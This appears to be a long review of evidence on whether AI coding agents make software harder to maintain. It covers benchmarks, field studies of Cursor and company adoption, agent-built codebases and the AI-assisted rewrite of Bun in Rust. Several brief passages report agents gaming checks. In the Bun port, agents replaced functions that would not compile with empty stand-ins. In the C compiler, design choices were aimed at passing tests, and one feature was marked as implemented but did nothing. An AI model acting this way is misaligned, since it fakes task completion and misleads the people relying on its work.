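The agent spread a defect by following the conventions of the code around it, which is usually good practice for programmers. Its code was short and easy to read, and tidier organisation would not have helped. A test that the agent could see might have stopped the mistake at the first task.

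Pan and colleagues also describe a case that looks more like rot. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling program, run on a newer version of Python. The developers defined some missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code in the project relied on those names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version, in code unrelated to the new task. But the case doesn't fit the experiment's stated rules, under which only the agent's own changes enter its copy of the program, and the paper doesn't explain how the project's later code got into that copy.

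### Whether working agent code is a sound foundation

The disadvantage of starting from agents' code disappeared once that code passed all earlier tests and the researchers had removed tasks it already solved. Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point for the next agent as the developers' code. They say their data exclude a disadvantage of more than half a point in solving the new task while keeping the earlier tests passing. For the new task alone, the interval extends to a disadvantage of 3.8 points.

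The result also comes from less than a third of the pairs, those in which the agent had so far done well. These tasks were easier, since even on the developers' history, agents completed 54.3% of them without breaking earlier work, compared with 23.7% of the rest. This difference doesn't bias the comparison, because both runs use the same tasks, but it limits what we can infer. If agents write their most tangled code when they struggle with a difficult change, the requirement that all tests pass will have removed many of the worst examples.

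Three tasks are also very few. If each change made every later one 0.1% harder, the third task would be 0.2% harder than the first, which no experiment of this size could detect. After 1,000 changes, the next one would be about 2.7 times as hard. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full before each task. The telephone switch's subsystem, by comparison, had 2,500 files, and its records covered years of edits.

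Pan and colleagues examined whether features of earlier changes, such as their size, their complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on them, predicted failures that occurred only on the agent's history. None of the six features they measured was clearly linked to these failures, but with only 36 such failures, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The clearest pattern was that when an agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed, agents were more likely to succeed only on the agent's history, and they used fewer tokens.

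Neither model in SWE-Maintain was among the strongest available. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 sequences of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, and the sequence continued whether or not the agent's last change had worked. The agents completed about 95% of requests when each one started from the developers' code. After all 20 requests in a sequence, the program passed every test in 51% of attempts on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5.

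The fall from 95% to 51% sounds like rapid decay, but long sequences fail often even if nothing decays. If each of 20 independent requests has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents completed 39% of sequences without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, which is close to this figure. The match doesn't rule out decay, because failures clustered in particular sequences. Clustering on its own would raise the share of perfect sequences and could hide some damage.

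A better test gives agents the same request in different code. Cuadron and Gupta let each agent retry its earlier requests until the results passed the hidden tests, then gave it the next request both in that code and in the developers' code. This comparison should be less selective than the one in SWE-Maintain, because retrying let an agent stay in it after a failed first attempt. Cuadron and Gupta also broke down success in the ordinary runs by how many earlier requests were still failing. The table shows the percentage of next requests that five of the models solved.

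| Model | Developers' code | Agent's own checked code | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 84.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |

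Across eleven models, the success rate on checked agent code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than on developers' code, and averaged about 1 point lower. This broadly supports Pan and colleagues. But for three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the disadvantage was 3 to 4 points and unlikely to be chance. The disadvantage looks larger when measured by failures, since Opus 5 failed 5.2% of requests on the developers' code and 8.8% on its own, an increase of about 70%. This is the most direct evidence in either experiment that agents' code can pass its tests and still be harder to build on.

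Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra showed no clear disadvantage of this kind, so better models may write code that is easier to extend. However, these projects were even smaller than those in SWE-Maintain, with a median of 424 lines at the start of their first sequence. And in a typical sequence of 20 requests, the longest chain in which each request used something the previous one had created was only seven requests long.

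Uncorrected mistakes did much more harm. The table exaggerates their effect somewhat, because agents fail more often during hard stretches of a project's history, when the next requests are also harder. To correct for this, Cuadron and Gupta also had agents attempt the requests that followed a mistake in the developers' code instead of their own, and there the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it failed the next request no more often than it would have if the code had been right from the start.

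The agents were poor at finding these mistakes on their own. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished changes, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, once after each failed request, raised the share of sequences completed from 51% to 59%. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, so an earlier test failed at some point in more of the sequences.

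Both benchmarks hide the tests for finished work from the agent, while a well-run project would keep those tests and run them after every change. The experiments therefore probably overstate how long a mistake would last in such a project. When Cuadron and Gupta made the earlier tests visible, the success rate rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean results. It rose equally on developers' code and agents' code, so the tests did not change which was better to build on.

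### Code that looks worse

Tests of a program's behaviour reveal little about how its code is organised. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined the code itself as agents extended it. The benchmark contains 36 problems with 196 stages in total. An agent starts from an empty folder, and the instructions describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the design and build on it in later stages.

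In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first it handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. If the agent writes the rules for Python into every function at the first stage, it will have to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth.

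Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that are copies of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function receives a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of branches plus one, as in the study of Linux's functions. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

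Suppose a program has two functions of complexity 5 with 16 lines each, and one of complexity 10 with 36 lines. Their weights are 20, 20 and 60, and erosion is zero because no function exceeds complexity 10. A programmer then adds two branches and 13 lines to the largest function. Its weight becomes 12 × 7 = 84 out of a total of 124, and erosion rises from zero to 68%. Because an ordinary edit can change the measure this abruptly in a small program, averages over many programs are more reliable.

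The researchers tested 15 models. Erosion rose from the first stage to the last in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. No model completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

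Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' programs and 0.34 for the projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion increased over time in only 53% of the projects, so this measure shows no strong general tendency for human code to decay. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps are hard to compare. An agent's step adds a substantial new feature to a young program, whereas a project's step is the interval between two randomly chosen commits (saved changes). People did not attempt the 36 problems, so we don't know how much their code would have eroded under the same demands.

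Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another sign of deterioration in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* They gave agents running on four models, including GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 75 sequences of about five tasks each in established Python libraries, and checked whether the agents called existing functions or wrote the same logic again. By the fifth task, 50.8% of sequences contained rewritten logic, up from 13.8% after the first, while the share of tests that passed barely changed.

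That increase doesn't show that the agents got worse, because once a sequence contains a duplicate, it is counted from then on. If 13.8% of sequences gained a duplicate at each task, independently of earlier tasks, about 52% would contain one after five tasks. Duplicates were accumulating at a roughly steady rate. Other figures do suggest a decline over the sequence. The share of the relevant library code that agents read fell from 83.6% to 35.4%. Where the reference solution reused earlier functions, the share of their own earlier functions that agents reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. They had read nearly all of those functions, so the drop in reuse wasn't caused by failing to find them.

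### Whether ugly code gets in the way

SlopCodeBench measured different outcomes from the experiments in which agents built successfully on their own working code, though the results seem to conflict. Orlanski and colleagues mainly measured how the code looked, while most of the losses in the other two experiments came from broken or unfinished earlier behaviour. Code can look worse without becoming harder to change, at least for a while.

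In SlopCodeBench, the share of stages at which a program passed the tests of its main new features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. But no agent attempted the later stages from a better-organised version of the same program, so the decline could reflect harder requirements, a larger program to read or the agent's earlier mistakes, as well as its untidy code.

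More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Orlanski and colleagues told some agents to avoid a list of bad habits, such as needless checks and over-complicated designs. The instructions cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If eroded code had been the main obstacle, agents with cleaner code should have passed more stages. Instead, the share of stages at which GPT 5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and across three models it fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The instructions may have distracted the agents from correctness, which would have hidden some of the benefit of cleaner code. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that untidy code was holding the agents back over a few stages. In most cases the code also kept deteriorating, though it started out cleaner.

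Duplicated code may cause problems much later. In the bicycle-hire program, the second copy of the hotel rule was harmless until the shop wanted to exempt members of the cycling club. Ma and colleagues mainly set tasks that involve adding new functions, so an agent would probably rarely need to change logic that existed in two places. That may be why so many duplicates had so little effect on the tests. A fairer trial would include requests that alter old rules and check whether the agent updated every copy.

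Code that suits agents might also be hard for people to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then randomly assigned one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or final code quality between those who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended code written without AI.

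The random assignment is a strength, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized difference reliably, but only 75 completed it. That gave them about a 57% chance of detecting such a difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants worked with interruptions, so many of the times were their own estimates. The second group also received only programs that had passed their tests, as in the reassuring comparison from SWE-Maintain.

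The trial took place mostly in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common. Members of the first group largely directed the work themselves, so they could notice and reject a poor design. The trial covers only one handover, from one programmer to the next. It is some evidence that occasional help from an AI assistant doesn't make code much harder for people to extend, but it didn't test what happens after an agent has made hundreds of changes that nobody read closely.

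All these experiments except the trial by Borg and colleagues used Python projects, most of them small. None had an agent maintain the software that runs it. Evidence from large systems could come from surveys of AI-written code in public projects, but that code has no matching version written by people. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) propose a way to create one in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, which is a study plan with no results yet. They intend to draw on 450 mature open-source projects with more than 628,000 recorded issues, which are requests to fix or change something. They will restore a project to its state just before a developer resolved an issue, then ask an agent to resolve it instead. They will use only developers' changes from before 2021, so that AI tools are unlikely to have influenced them.

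Coppola and colleagues will test three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5. They will check whether each one changes the same packages, classes and functions as the developer did, then run automatic tools on both versions to compare 110 measures of maintainability, such as complexity and duplication. Because an agent may find a good solution in a different place, they will also examine a sample of the disagreements by hand. The study should show whether agents' individual changes look worse than people's in projects much larger than those in SWE-Maintain.

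The study planned by Coppola and colleagues will be less informative about rot, because every task will start from the developers' code, as in SWE-bench. The researchers plan to estimate the effect over many releases by adding up the differences between the agents' changes and the developers'. They acknowledge that this treats the changes as independent. If an agent's first ten changes made its eleventh worse, the total would not include the extra damage. To detect that damage, researchers would have to keep an agent working for hundreds of changes on a program too large to read in one go, with the old tests running throughout. Every so often, they would have a fresh agent attempt the same request in that program and in the developers' version, to check whether the gap between the two results had grown.

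## AI-written code in working projects

Companies already use agents to build real products, including programs much larger than those in the benchmarks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into the shared version of a program) in May. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

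These shares depend on what they cover. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote all of Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny's code, while a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives a share of 100%, but for a single product at OpenAI. Companies also have to decide how to count a line that an agent wrote and a person then edited. They do this counting themselves, and they sell AI coding tools. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim about Anthropic.

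Anthropic also says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports the company's concession that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If people still wrote a fifth of that code, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. Claude may therefore be writing a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written, and someone will have to maintain it. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* quotes Anthropic as rating Claude's code "roughly at parity" with its engineers' own, up from "somewhat worse" in late 2025.

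### Problems that stay in public code

Outsiders can inspect AI-written code in public projects if they can find it. Some AI tools leave a name, an email address or a "co-authored by" line in the commits they help to write in Git, the program most projects use to store their history. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces and found 302,579 usable commits by five assistants, including Claude, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in 6,299 fairly popular projects. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and confirmed all 99 that were still available. The method misses any AI use that leaves no trace.

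Liu and colleagues ran static analysis tools on the files before and after each commit. These tools look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They attributed a problem to a commit only if it appeared afterwards, but not before, and was on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 problems this way. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that catches every error and ignores it. These make a program harder to understand but may never make it fail. Another 6% were mistakes that could make the program fail, and 5% were security risks. About 91% of commits introduced no problems, so the rest averaged more than 17 each.

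Of the problems the researchers could trace to the latest version of a project, 22.7% were still there. This share hardly depended on age, at 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Perhaps they fix most problems soon or not at all, though the older commits also came from different projects and earlier tools. The real share may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted a problem as gone if someone had deleted the file.

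The commits that introduced these half a million problems also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of the reported problems weren't real.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human ones, because they could not reliably identify commits written without AI. The study therefore can't show that AI-written code is worse than human code. It also can't show much about rot because, as the researchers acknowledge, static analysis misses most damage to a program's design. For example, it would probably give no warning about the two copies of the rule about hotel guests in the bicycle-hire program.

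### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a comparison group in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, their study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files at once. Some developers save instructions for Cursor among a project's files, so the researchers dated its adoption from the first commit that touched those instructions. They found 806 projects with such files on GitHub, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were typically small, with medians of three contributors and 209 commits.

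For each of these projects, He and colleagues looked for up to three others that used the same main programming language and hadn't adopted Cursor, but seemed equally likely to, judging by their age and recent activity. This produced a comparison group of 1,380 projects. The researchers used this group and each adopter's own history to estimate what would have happened without Cursor. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

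In the first month, adopters added an estimated three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor, and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure showed a clear gain. But static analysis warnings and code complexity stayed higher than expected, by 30% and 42% over the whole period after adoption. Complexity here is a score for how hard the code is to follow, added up over the whole program.

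Most of this increase may have come from the projects growing. In another statistical model, which tracks changes in a project's size more closely, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. Agents may have helped developers write ordinary code faster, with its usual problems, and made it somewhat more complex.

He and colleagues also tested whether worse code slows later work, which is closer to rot than anything in Liu and colleagues' study. Across all the projects, with or without Cursor, those where complexity or warnings had risen tended to add fewer lines the next month, after adjusting for size and previous output. But complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's benefit. The actual increases were much smaller, so they can explain only part of the slowdown.

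The researchers think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, projects continued to move faster. This only weakly supports the researchers' explanation, because people are also more likely to edit those instructions when they are busy. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a team that spent a month merging duplicated rules would seem to have slowed down even if it had made every later change easier.

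### A company that doubled its output

Some of the same researchers later found a much longer-lasting gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for approval) each engineer merged. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, and by the end of the study period it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

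The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using other developers' output in the same month to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

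The benefit depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories (separately stored codebases) the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. We'd expect this difference if old code had rotted in ways that AI couldn't easily overcome. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which AI tools may handle better, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

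Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within two weeks of merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, by 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times in the fitted model. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

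A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden increase in broken changes, but it is a poor measure of rot. Developers revert a change when it does something wrong and someone notices soon enough, whereas rot can come from changes that work exactly as intended. The shop in the bicycle-hire example had no reason to revert the check for the letter H, since its messages were correct. By the time the second copy caused trouble, undoing the original change would have brought back the complaints from hotel guests. Other work may also depend on an old change, so developers are more likely to add a correction than to revert it.

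The revert rate can also stay flat while the total damage grows. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, then later merges 2,000 a month and reverts 40. The rate is still 2%, but twice as many changes stay in the program each month, including any that make later work harder.

People also had fewer chances to notice poor design. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues say that their measures don't capture maintainability and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

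It isn't clear how common this decline in review is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

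### Codebases that agents wrote

At the company in the 2026 study, agents joined a codebase that people had been building since 2012. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned its engineers from writing any code. The engineers instead instructed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote the program, its tests and its documentation. After five months, the repository had about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

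The code began to drift because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep pace with the agents. They then wrote down principles, such as using one shared function instead of several separate versions. Codex now regularly searches for code that breaks these principles and submits corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

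The team also restricted dependencies from early on. Each area of the product has six layers, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks reject anything else. If we treat each layer as one module, changes can spread in at most 21 of the 36 ordered pairs, a propagation cost of 58%. Without the rule, a few convenient links could raise it to 100%.

The agents' instructions also rotted. The team had put all its guidance in one large file, which filled with outdated rules that Codex couldn't distinguish from current ones. The engineers replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to separate documents, and they have an agent look for documents that no longer match the code. Lopopolo says the approach has worked so far, but that nobody yet knows how coherent the architecture of such a system will remain over years. He gives no measurements of whether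 the code became harder to change, and OpenAI sells Codex.

An experiment at Anthropic had more serious problems. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

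Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests to block such changes, but when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and repairs still frequently broke working code. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. He had already assigned one agent to merge duplicated code, another to criticise and restructure the design, and a third to maintain the documentation. People were less involved in the daily work than at OpenAI, but Carlini chose these roles and built the tests that guided the agents.

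This looks like a program approaching the point at which each repair creates about one new fault. But the hardest tasks were also left until last, which may explain the pattern instead. One required code for an old 16-bit mode that had to fit within 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version took up more than 60. A test of the two explanations would give agents the same late tasks in a better-organised compiler with the same features. The limit also moved as the models improved. The earlier Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project.

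Some of the weaknesses probably came from how the agents designed the compiler rather than from accumulated changes. Lattner, who had built a well-known C compiler, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found a sensible textbook structure that was largely in place from the first major commit. But he thought several choices were made to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside the tests. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that at least one feature meant to speed up compiled programs did nothing, although it was described in the code as implemented.

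The agents also seem to have replaced much of their own work. Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits by Claude in the compiler's repository. These commits added nearly 500,000 lines, about five times the size Carlini reports for the compiler, though the count may include tests, documentation and work done after his account. Still, agents that rewrite their code this often might remove early mistakes before much depends on them, or they might keep introducing new ones.

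OpenAI's codebase was about ten times as large as the compiler, and Lopopolo reports no similar barrier. His team's continual clean-up and strict layers may have helped. The type of product could also explain the difference. A mistake in one part of a compiler can silently spoil the output of all the others, while many features of an ordinary application are largely independent.

### What a year or two of records can show

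According to Anthropic, the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so most projects that use agents probably started using them within the past year. That could be far too short a time to detect rot. In the telephone switch's records, the share of changes that touched several files fell while the subsystem was new and then rose for seven years. Someone who had studied only the first two years might have concluded that the code was getting easier to change. Agents may cause rot sooner by making changes faster, but we don't know whether they can do ten years of damage in one year.

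Projects also choose when to adopt their tools. A developer may set up Cursor just before building a large new feature, which would produce a burst of new code and complexity even if Cursor had no effect. He and colleagues matched projects on their past activity, which doesn't reveal such plans. The developers at the software company all faced the same target, which reduces this problem, but the most enthusiastic ones may have changed how they worked at the same time as they adopted AI.

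The models kept changing too. Most projects in the Cursor study adopted it before April 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now. The developers at the software company worked across three major releases of Claude, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these releases from those of the growing use of AI. When they tested a false release date, in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

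Better models can hide rot. If a program becomes 20% harder to change each year while the agents become twice as capable, its owner will see changes getting easier. The owner may reasonably be satisfied, but the extra difficulty would remain and would begin to show if the models stopped improving. It would show sooner in a project that had to switch to a cheaper and weaker model.

It's also uncertain how much warnings and complexity scores matter to agents. In the Cursor study, higher scores came before slower growth, but in the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, agents that wrote tidier code didn't pass more tests. Researchers designed these measures for code that people read. A function that tires a human reader may give an agent no trouble, while an undocumented assumption shared by two simple functions could lead both people and agents into mistakes.

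Companies could measure the difficulty of changes more directly when agents make them, because agents leave a record of the tokens used, failed attempts and time taken for each task, which human programmers seldom do. At the company that doubled its output, recorded spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore grew about twelvefold. Developers were also handing over more of their work and submitting larger changes, so this increase isn't evidence of rot. To detect rot, a company would have to keep the model and the kind of task the same for several years.

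## Rewriting old systems, by people and by AI

An owner who can't tell how far a program has rotted still has to choose between repairing it and rewriting it. Programmers have traditionally advised against rewriting. The best-known argument against it is Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, cites the essay as the conventional view but thinks coding agents have changed the tradeoff.

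### Why rewrites by people often fail

Spolsky argued that old code looks ugly partly because it contains years of bug fixes. A function may be long because one line handles computers that run out of memory and another handles users who pull out a disk too soon. Often the code is the only record of these problems. Programmers who rewrite the code from scratch lose the fixes and have to rediscover the problems through new complaints.

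The old system also keeps changing while the programmers work. Suppose it has 1,000 features and the team can reproduce 300 a year. If the old system doesn't change, the rewrite takes a little over three years. If it gains 100 features a year, the team closes the gap by only 200 a year and needs five years. If it gains 200 a year, the team needs ten years. The owner could freeze the old system, but its users would go years without improvements.

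Netscape ran into this problem with its web browser. It released version 4 in June 1997 and published the source code in March 1998. That October, the developers gave up on the old code for displaying pages and decided to build the next version around a new engine. Netscape skipped version 5 and released version 6 in November 2000, almost three and a half years after version 4. Microsoft released two major versions of Internet Explorer in the meantime. Netscape built version 6 from unfinished code, which the developers didn't consider ready for version 1.0 of their own browser, Mozilla, until June 2002.

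Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. That may be too harsh, because Microsoft was giving its own browser away with Windows, and Netscape would probably have lost many users anyway. The rewrite eventually succeeded as software, and its code became the basis of Firefox, but it came too late to help Netscape.

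The cost of the FBI's Virtual Case File is clearer. In 2001, the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to give its old case-management system a modern interface. After the attacks of 11 September, it decided to replace the whole system. Harry Goldstein's *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005) describes how the requirements kept changing while SAIC wrote about 700,000 lines of code. SAIC delivered the program in December 2003, but the FBI refused to accept it and abandoned the project in 2005. The project had cost $170 million, including $105 million for code the FBI couldn't use. Its successor, Sentinel, had a budget of $451 million and didn't come into full use until 2012.

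Faster programming might not have saved the Virtual Case File, because the FBI had not decided what it wanted, its senior technology managers kept leaving, and it planned to move everyone to the new system at once. An AI contractor might have delivered the wrong program in a month. But that would have wasted much less money, and the FBI could have tried again while the same managers were still there.

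The Netscape and FBI rewrites are famous because they went so badly, so they don't show how often rewrites fail. Programmers have less reason to write about a replacement that arrived on time and that users hardly noticed.

### A redesign that restored modularity

Mozilla's developers also achieved one of the few structural improvements that researchers have measured. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* examined the browser before and after a 1998 redesign meant to make it more modular. According to the working-paper version of the study, propagation cost fell from about 17% in April to under 3% in December. A change to an average file could have spread to roughly 290 of about 1,700 files before the redesign, and to about 40 of 1,500 afterwards. By this measure, the redesigned browser was more modular than a version of Linux of similar size, which had a propagation cost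 of about 5%.

People can therefore undo a lot of tangling in months, at least in a program of this size. But the redesign overlapped with the decision to drop the old display code, so some of the improvement may have come from deleting tangled files rather than separating them. Netscape still needed almost two more years to release a browser based on the code, because a more modular program can lack most of the features users expect.

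### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest well-documented rewrite by AI is that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner started writing Bun in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in another language, Rust.

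Bun's problem with Zig was memory management. JavaScript frees memory automatically when a program no longer needs it, but Zig leaves this to the programmer. Bun had to combine the two, and its developers kept finding places where it freed memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. By 2026, though, Bun had half a million lines of code in Zig, the language Sumner originally chose. He estimates that rewriting them in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He says the team would never have done this.

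Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

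When the agents first tried to compile the translated code, they got about 16,000 errors, which they divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's tests, which Bun's developers had written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, eleven days after the work began, once every test passed on all six supported platforms.

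Sumner mostly corrected the process instead of the code. Agents that shared a copy of the project had started undoing each other's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. Other agents, told to make the code compile, replaced the functions that wouldn't with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He also read much of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side.

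Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so the agents had help from someone who had what Naur called the program's theory. Many owners of old systems no longer employ anyone like that. Many also lack tests as thorough as Bun's, and would have to write them by studying what the old program does.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That figure excludes Sumner's time, the months of work that followed the merge, and the years people had spent writing tests.

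### What went wrong afterwards

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the port. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's "assert" function checks that a condition is true, and it always runs the code inside its brackets. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose skips the whole line in the version that users run. In one place, the code inside the brackets also added a file to a list, so the released version never added the file, even though the developers' test version did.

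Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had set the size of a block of storage to 64, down from the original 2,048, as a placeholder that nobody replaced. Bun could then handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. This limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program when it reached the mistake, whereas the fast Zig version would have written past the end of the storage.

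Sumner reports that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that hosts TypeScript applications, also adopted the Rust version before the stable release. The company had run into memory leaks in Bun under real load, and says it chose the new version because of test results.

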